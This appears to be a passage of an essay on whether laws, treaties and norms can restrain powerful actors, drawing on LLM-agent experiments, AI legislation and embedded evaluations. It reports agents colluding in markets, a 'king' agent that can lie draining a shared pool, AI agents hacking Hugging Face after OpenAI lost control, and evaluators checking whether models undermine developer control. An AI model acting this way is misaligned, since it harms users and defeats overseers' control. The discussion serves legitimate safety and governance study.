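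In a second condition, the agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs that changed catch limits, fines, savings or membership. Software tested each proposal, the agents voted, and the software applied every law that won a majority. The share of runs without starvation rose to 75%. The increase is encouraging but uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made.

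Laws hardly helped when the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents. Groups avoided starvation in 2.5% of runs with laws and in none without them. The agents often proposed expelling somebody, the obvious remedy, and then voted against it. Across all the standard runs, they passed only 1.6% of expulsion laws when the preview of the law's effects named the agent to be expelled.

To find out why, Rehm showed voters different versions of one expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when it would remove a named agent immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen in a later crisis. Showing them the full program didn't close the gap, even though most described the removal in their own words. A proposer could therefore get a harsh law passed by delaying its effects, which is a reason to be cautious about letting AI agents vote on rules for each other.

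Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised survival to 15%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised survival to 27.5%, because the agents voted to share the reserve and seldom tried to expel anyone. The institution's rules were the same in that case, so whether a law worked depended partly on how much there was to share.

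### Who pays for punishment

Software enforced Rehm's laws, so nobody had to spend time or money on punishing offenders. In many real institutions somebody has to do this, and everyone would prefer that it be somebody else. Economists study this problem with public goods games, in which players pay into a common pot that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) summarises classic experiments with people, in which cooperation lasted when players could pay to punish each other, and many chose to join groups that allowed punishment.

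Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the same choice. Seven agents played 15 rounds and each received 20 tokens per round. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6, so if all seven were in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens (1.6 ÷ 7) for each token it contributed. Each round, the agents could join a group without sanctions or one where they could spend a token to take three tokens from another agent or give it one.

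Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 chose the group with sanctions almost every time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in the original experiment. Agents running on OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, chose that group only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. Several of them explained that keeping their tokens paid best, which is true for an individual in that game.

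To enforce cooperation, people handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. Because the agents chose their own group, the experiment can't separate the effect of the sanctions from the kind of agent that joined. Joining the group with sanctions didn't ensure high contributions, since one version of o3-mini always chose that group and still contributed only 11 tokens. Two of the nine models had a single run each, and today's reasoning models are several generations newer than those tested.

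Other evidence is less favourable to sanctions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that costly punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. The models tended to punish the agents that contributed most. An institution that works because people resent free riders may not work among agents that respond differently.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares eight arrangements in a simulated market. Eighteen copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 produced and bartered three goods for 200 rounds, and any of them could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. The experimenters gradually added saboteurs that always cheated, until they made up 16 of the 34 agents. Honest agents earned an average of 1,209 points when they could only talk and 685 when they could pay to punish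 cheats, the lowest average of the eight arrangements. Those that could punish were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteurs arrived.

A neutral mediator did best, at 1,556 points. If both partners handed it a trade, it exchanged the goods so that neither could cheat. Signed contracts with penalties did slightly worse than talk alone, because agents rejected many of them or let them expire, and trade fell by more than three-quarters. Preventing a breach with little effort therefore worked better than punishing it afterwards, at least in this market. With only one run per arrangement, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

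Even with good rules, how models are trained may matter. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts can't cover every situation, no mechanism can make purely self-interested agents achieve the best outcome for the group. Agents that also care about the group can achieve it.

### A written ban and an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether stating a rule is enough. Two AI agents each ran a firm and decided every round how much of two goods to produce. The firms couldn't communicate, but each could see what the other had produced. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, with each leaving one good to the other.

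In the market that the experiment was designed to replicate, the two firms are tempted to divide the goods between them because each would earn more than by competing. The price of each good is 100 minus half the number of units sold. Each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the lower-cost good is different for each firm. If the firms compete and neither can gain by changing its output alone, they sell about 73 units of each good at a price of about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm sells only the good it makes more cheaply and limits output to 60 units, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800.

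To deter collusion, a penalty therefore has to cost a firm more than 356 a round on average. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a firm's profit for the round, or 630 in this example, so it would work if the firm had a more than 56% chance of paying it. The highest fine was the whole profit, so a 20% chance would be enough.

The experimenters ran 90 simulations in each of three conditions, using models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. The first condition had no rule. In the second, each firm's prompt contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored the market and applied published penalties that escalated from a warning to fines and suspension. Firms that changed their behaviour could return to good standing.

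| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |

The ban made hardly any difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with it than without it. The enforced rules lowered the score for all six combinations of models, including pairs from different companies. They did so through frequent punishment. The program issued 427 fines in 90 runs, which means the agents kept breaking the rules.

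The large effect has two possible explanations besides deterrence. The program looked for the same signs of market division that the experimenters used to score the outcome, so a firm could have learned to avoid only those signs. The enforced condition also gave each firm a notice about its status every round, and these reminders alone might have changed some behaviour. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would measure the effect of the reminders.

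The score also measures how firms divide a market, not what customers pay, so a market can look severely collusive even when customers pay low prices. In the experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replicated, firms often made about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. With 85 units of each good on sale, the formula above gives a price of 57.5, which is lower than the competitive price of 63.

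Still, the contrast between the ban and the penalties matches the racing game's prediction, since dividing the market pays until a penalty removes the profit. A ban in a prompt is also weaker than a constitution that a developer trains into a model, so the result doesn't show that written principles are useless.

### When one agent outgrows the rule

These experiments support part of Vinding's claim. A shared rule can change what many agents do without anyone retraining them, and the same penalties can work on models from competing companies. But the money is imaginary, the groups are small, and copies of one model are probably easier to influence as a group than a mixed population. The most important limitation for choosing between the two strategies is that nearly all the experiments give every agent equal power.

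A more direct test would keep one rule in force while raising one agent's share of the group's resources, perhaps from an equal share to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. At each step, the experimenters would record how often that agent broke the rule, how often others punished it, and whether the punishment changed its next move. They would then lower its share again to see whether the rule became effective again. Using groups of different models would make the result more realistic.

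The punishment rate in the public goods game can be used to estimate how large a share one agent can hold before the others can no longer restrain it. If a token spent on punishment destroys three of the target's, and one agent owns a share w of all the tokens, the others can destroy at most 3 × (1 − w). That is enough to ruin the large agent only if w is below 75%. The large agent can ruin all the others if 3w is greater than 1 − w, which happens when w exceeds 25%. Each side can therefore ruin the other when w is between 25% and 75%, but above 75% only the large agent can. The rule would probably fail well before w reached 75%, because the others would have to spend nearly everything they owned and each would want someone else to spend their tokens instead.

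An outside program that fined the agent a percentage of its profits would not weaken in this way, though a fixed fine would matter less as the agent grew. But somebody has to run the program, so a harder version of the test would let the large agent spend its resources on changing the rule or replacing the enforcer.

None of the experiments above does this. Ng and Shen's saboteurs made up nearly half of the market, but each was small, and honest agents could trade with someone else. The honest agents would have had fewer alternatives if a single agent had owned half of the goods.

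Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, comes closest. Four agents share a pool of $120 for twelve rounds, and whatever they leave doubles, up to the original amount. In the first version, the agents have equal power, and each can take up to $30 a round. In the second, a "boss" has the same limit but chooses after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table gives the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

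| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models Borah tested, survival fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. The drop was clearest with GPT-5, whose agents preserved the pool in every run when the $30 limit applied to everyone and in none when the king was exempt.

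Borah adapted the design from an experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker in which 280 people played in groups of four. In that experiment too, giving one player such power pushed groups towards overuse. The people played only once, so they had no later rounds to save the resource for.

The steps in Borah's experiment change what the powerful agent is allowed to do, while the proposed test would change how much it owns. Nobody can punish the king, and he breaks no rule by emptying the pool. The results therefore show what happens when one agent is exempted from a limit, but not how strong an agent must become before it can ignore a limit that still applies to it.

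The kings' behaviour was also a poor way to make money. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If all four take $15 each round, the pool refills and each earns $20, or $240 over the game. A king who empties the pool in the first round earns at most $40. Most of these collapses are therefore evidence of short-sightedness, and a more capable agent might preserve the pool for selfish reasons.

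In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last one, when there were no later rounds to protect. If experimenters had stopped such a run early, they would have concluded that the king was restrained. The proposed test should therefore include long runs, some with a known end and some without, because an agent that obeys out of self-interest looks the same as one that accepts the rule until obeying stops benefiting it.

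## The record of laws, treaties and norms

Governments have tried for centuries to bind powerful actors with rules, with much more at stake than in small experiments. Their record provides evidence that those experiments can't on whether rules and norms change what powerful actors do when obeying is against their interests, and whether the change outlasts the people who brought it about.

### Treaties

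Treaties are a hard test for formal institutions because no world government enforces them. More than 250,000 exist. Steven Hoffman, who led the first attempt to bring together the research on whether they work, writes for Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years. His team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects.

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, pooled the 82 better studies of treaties' effects. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. An enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that showed potential to improve results in those weaker fields.

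Trade treaties probably do well because each member has something the others want. A country that breaks a tariff agreement can expect its partners to raise tariffs in return, but a country that tortures prisoners does its treaty partners no direct harm, so they have little reason to retaliate. This fits the racing game, in which care became the better choice only once racing carried an expected penalty. But the review also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments regarded as normal, and much less through slow legal processes. That is closer to the testing game, in which behavior depends on expectations.

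The average is hard to interpret because governments choose which treaties to join. A ban on torture looks effective if the countries that sign it rarely torture anyone, and useless if it attracts governments that want to improve their reputation with little effort. The studies also cover a tiny fraction of all treaties, and some treaties outside trade are well-known successes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining was the only way to keep buying them.

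An AI safety treaty would resemble a security treaty more than a tariff agreement, so campaigners have reason to start with low expectations. It might do better if, like the Montreal Protocol, it restricted trade with non-members. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and a treaty that let only its members buy them would give governments a reason to join and comply. It would be harder to enforce than the protocol's ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, which had affordable substitutes.

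### How long institutions and values last

From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the mita, Spain's colonial government forced certain districts in the Andes to send a seventh of their working-age men each year to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, asked whether the system still affects the people who live in those districts.

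Poor districts might have been poor even without the mita, so comparing them with the rest of Peru would prove little. Dell instead used regression discontinuity, comparing households just inside an old boundary with households just outside it. She focused on a stretch where the two sides had been similar. If land, altitude and population change only gradually across the boundary but incomes drop abruptly, the boundary itself is the most likely cause.

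Almost two centuries after the mita ended, households on the mita side consume about 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth is about 6 percentage points higher. Dell traced the effect through land ownership and public services. The mita districts had fewer large landowners and less schooling. Dell also found that they have poorer road connections today and many more subsistence farmers.

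The effects of an institution can last much longer than the institution. This supports a durable d, the effect of institutional work in a world of distributed power, but it doesn't support confidence about the direction of that effect. The Spanish Crown wanted metal, and its officials could hardly have foreseen that forced labour would determine which villages had good roads four centuries later. The role of the large landowners is also surprising. Many people would have expected large estates to make a district poorer, so a reformer in 1573 who wanted to help the region's distant future might have started by keeping large landowners out.

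Values can last even longer. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) compares German towns where people murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, blaming them for the plague, with towns that had no such massacres. Nearly six hundred years later, the towns with massacres had more anti-Jewish violence in the 1920s, more votes for the Nazi Party and more deportations. Many of them had no Jewish residents for centuries in between, so parents must have passed on the hatred without any contact with Jews.

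The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration. Openness to outsiders seems to wear down inherited attitudes of any kind, including the good values people hope to make last. Advanced AI may change the work people do and who they spend time with much faster than medieval trade did.

Studies of this type can mislead because neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons, so almost any old map will match some modern one. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly replaced the historical causes in several published studies with random patterns that were clustered in a similar way, and many of the random patterns predicted the modern outcomes about as well. Dell's comparison of close neighbours reduces this problem but does not remove it. The literature also makes persistence look more common than it is, because researchers have much less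 reason to write about values from 1350 that nobody holds any more.

### The nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If a norm explains this, it is the best example of a norm restraining the world's most powerful actors.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that a norm against using nuclear weapons partly explains why the United States has not used them since 1945. Fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because the United States held back even against opponents with no nuclear weapons, as in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991. Tannenwald examined records of discussions among American officials. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that they already felt constrained by it. She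 found that by 1991 officials hardly treated nuclear weapons as an option.

For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed Americans about using nuclear weapons. They asked people to imagine that terrorists were building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory, which the US military could destroy with conventional or nuclear weapons. Fewer than one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of success, but about half did when the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%. In a later survey by Sagan and Valentino, close to 60% approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

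The surveys show that most of the public's reluctance to use nuclear weapons disappears once the weapons have a clear military advantage. The surveys are weaker evidence about governments, because a person who answers a questionnaire doesn't have to give the order or live with having given it. Tannenwald's evidence concerns the people who would decide, but the records seldom show whether an official who advised against a nuclear strike was obeying a norm, feared that other countries would copy the precedent, or thought the bomb would be of little use against soldiers scattered through a forest.

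The two accounts differ most about what happens when the temptation to break a norm is strong, which is the situation that matters for AI. Since 1945, nuclear weapons have rarely offered a decisive benefit with few drawbacks, so states have seldom been strongly tempted to break the norm against using them. A developer or state that believed a few more months of racing would bring lasting dominance would be far more tempted. If the norm resembles the attitudes in the surveys, it would fail under that much temptation.

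### What the AI laws require

The first laws aimed at frontier developers are now in force and provide some evidence of how institutions directly affect AI companies. The table compares the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duties | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, with extra duties normally above 10^25 operations of training | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data. For the largest models also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
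| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, defined much as in California | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
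| White House accord | Companies that signed | Outside auditors or evaluators | None |

Illinois has a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and finds that all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is about $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. Suppose the company could gain $100 million by skipping a required safety test. A 7% chance of the full European fine would make that unprofitable, but in California skipping the test would be profitable even if a fine were certain, unless the state could prove more than a hundred violations.

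The laws also use training compute, a poor measure, to determine which models count as dangerous. The Epoch AI estimates discussed earlier put DeepSeek-V3.2 below both thresholds and Grok 4 above them, although the two models are about equally capable. GPT-5 would also be under California's threshold if Epoch's speculative figure is right. The laws partly correct for this. The European Commission can put a model in the top category for other reasons, and California's law applies to a developer once it has trained any model above the threshold.

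#### Europe

The EU's rules for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. So far the clearest change in behaviour has been that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed a detailed code of practice, published in July 2025, as a way of showing that they comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

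Signing is a weak form of compliance, and most of the companies that signed had already published safety policies. Enforcement is also too recent for the absence of a fine to mean much. But the law applies to American and Chinese companies that want European customers, which partly addresses the problem of foreign developers ignoring a domestic rule and gaining from racing. Its weakness is that the duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and it is less clear how far they cover a model used only inside the company.

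#### California

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts how California's law became a compromise. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, an emergency "kill switch" and clearer liability for harm. He signed SB 53 a year later. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic supported SB 53 but would have preferred a national law. A company in the racing game would also support the state law while preferring a national one.

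SB 53 mostly lets developers write their own rules. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), this is because companies have most of the expertise and a legislature that acts too early may entrench bad rules. The state makes companies disclose evidence about the safety practices they design, and gives government bodies the means to check it. The law serves as much to gather evidence for later laws as to restrain developers.

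SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, but the developer may replace that framework if it explains the change. This limits what the law can hold a company to. The law had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was the first serious test of incident reporting, and California's AI safety law didn't cover it. The law requires reports only of incidents that involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, defined by thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet the threshold, although hundreds of AI agents had broken into another company's systems. A broader definition would not have been enough either, because a company can't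 report an incident it hasn't noticed. The California Department of Justice notes in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

California therefore turned to much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers dangerous. Such an order could hurt a large company far more than a $1 million fine. General laws can cover technology that nobody foresaw, but a judge who has never trained an AI model may have to decide what counts as adequate containment.

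Newsom responded to the attack by ordering state agencies to propose stronger rules, including some he had vetoed two years earlier. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California published its recommendations on 18 November, among them safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and plans for emergencies. The legislature would still have to turn them into law.

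California has also begun to regulate auditors before requiring audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that two laws signed in September will make AI auditors register from 2029 and bar them from auditing companies when other interests would impair their judgement. Newsom's order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. No developer has to hire one of these auditors, so the checking that "trust but verify" depends on is still mostly optional, though having hired one may help a developer in court if its AI causes harm.

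The main documented effect of these laws is that companies publish and explain more. Nobody has shown that any of them made a developer delay a model or train it differently. New York and Illinois adopted California's approach within about a year, although New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. Such laws bind companies without legislators having to persuade each company's leaders.

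### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

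The accord has no inspectors or fines, so it would change nothing in the racing game. It could still matter in the testing game, where companies will be careful if they expect others to be. Six rivals made the same promise in public on the same day, which gives each some reason to expect the others to keep it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced outside assessments in November, it said the assessments supported its commitments under the accord.

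That is the best available evidence of an effect, but it is weak, because OpenAI had promised outside evaluation before it signed and California had opened an investigation. The promise is also unenforceable and easy to reinterpret, since the accord lets the company decide how much its auditor may see.

### From a call for caution to evaluators in the building

OpenAI's earlier promise to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" was part of an attempt to create a norm. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of the most advanced models. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators and coordinate the pace of their work, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else to do so, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would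 match this commitment.

Anthropic took 33 days to begin providing such access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive access and would publish its results. Anthropic also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Accenture is an awkward choice to evaluate Anthropic, whose own criteria include independence from the company under evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025 and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A consulting firm that depends on selling a developer's products has a reason not to embarrass that developer. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate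 a developer while doing other significant business with it.

OpenAI took 65 days. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the day California sued it, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Their assignments are substantial:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
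- Apollo Research will check whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work there for four months.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
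- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the researcher Sydney Von Arx, who said that only two of the four groups assessing OpenAI seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any serious conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

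The rules on publication are better than those on access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Outsiders will therefore be able to judge how much the evaluators were allowed to see, which matters because the norm depends on companies believing that their rivals comply.

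Mowshowitz seems right to conclude that the programme is welcome but doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the accord but omits Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. The accord may have given the company an easier commitment to meet.

Employees may also be too afraid to speak. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on employees to point out what they have missed will learn less if employees expect to lose their jobs for it.

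The call to slow down has had less effect than the call for evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November. The release dates don't suggest that the companies agreed to slow down, though we can't tell from the dates whether they trained those models more slowly than they otherwise would have.

The theory of norms would predict this difference. A company that admits a few evaluators gives up some secrecy and faces some embarrassment, but it can go first without losing much, and its rivals look bad if they refuse. A company that slows down alone could lose its lead. The less demanding norm was the one that spread, and it weakened as it spread. It also spread quickly. Two competing companies had outsiders at work or under contract about two months after one essay, whereas California needed more than a year after its 2024 veto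 to bring even a transparency law into force.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the pledges may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings do not affect decisions about development. If a developer postponed a model because METR advised it to, that would be the first strong evidence that this norm changes conduct.

### How public values reach AI systems

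Vinding's case for the institutional strategy also relies on societal values reaching AI systems. These values can do so without any law, through training text, customer demand and public consultation.

Language models first learn by predicting human writing, including what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI affects how models behave. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on text with different amounts of added material about AI. Extra documents about AI that misbehaves made the models misbehave more often in tests. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of bad answers from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

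If larger models respond in the same way, a society's stories and arguments about AI influence the models of every developer that trains on them, so people can have this influence without knowing which developer will win. But the researchers added a great many documents written for the purpose, whereas one essayist's share of the internet is negligible. Developers can also strengthen this influence or cut it off, because they choose what to filter out and increasingly train on text that other models have written.

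Customers have a faster effect. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o. Many people had become attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI then made GPT-5 friendlier, and didn't retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Together with the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, this is good evidence that demand shapes a model's character. Demand may transmit the wrong values, though, because people who sincerely want honest advice may still reward the model that praises them. Customers also have no direct influence over a model that a company uses only for its own research.

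Public consultation comes closest to asking people what they think is right. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Roughly half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. A test model trained on the public's version was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's list and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added one principle, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI's 2025 survey also led to some changes in its Model Spec.

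These consultations show that ordinary people can change a model's rules, but the company decides whom to ask and which answers to use. A thousand people chose among principles for a system that millions use, and Anthropic kept one new principle from the consultation. Consultation depends on the goodwill of the few people who write the documents, so reformers who want it to have more influence might do better to campaign for a law that requires it.

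### The missing precedent

All of these institutions dealt with parties that others could still punish. The European Union can fine OpenAI because OpenAI needs European customers, California can sue it because its offices and managers are there, and countries can retaliate against a treaty partner that breaks its commitments. None of these institutions has faced an actor with a decisive strategic advantage, so their record is evidence about d, and about c only to the extent that institutions act before someone gains that advantage.

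The closest precedents for norms restraining a dominant power are imperfect. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it didn't use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building one. But it had few bombs and a population tired of war, and the nuclear taboo Tannenwald describes had barely begun to form, so its restraint owed little to a norm.

The Spanish conquest of the Inca shows that an institution can survive the arrival of a much stronger power but lose its original purpose. The Inca state had a labour tax under which communities took turns working for the common good and the ruler. Spain kept the tax and its name but used it to supply the mines with workers.

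In 1542 the Spanish Crown tried to protect conquered Indigenous people by restricting settlers' right to their labour. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy sent to enforce the new laws, and the Crown withdrew some of the most important restrictions. It was later able to defeat the rebels because it still had ships, soldiers and money that the settlers needed or feared. The settlers could do almost as they liked with the people around them, but they still had a stronger power above them, which the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would not.
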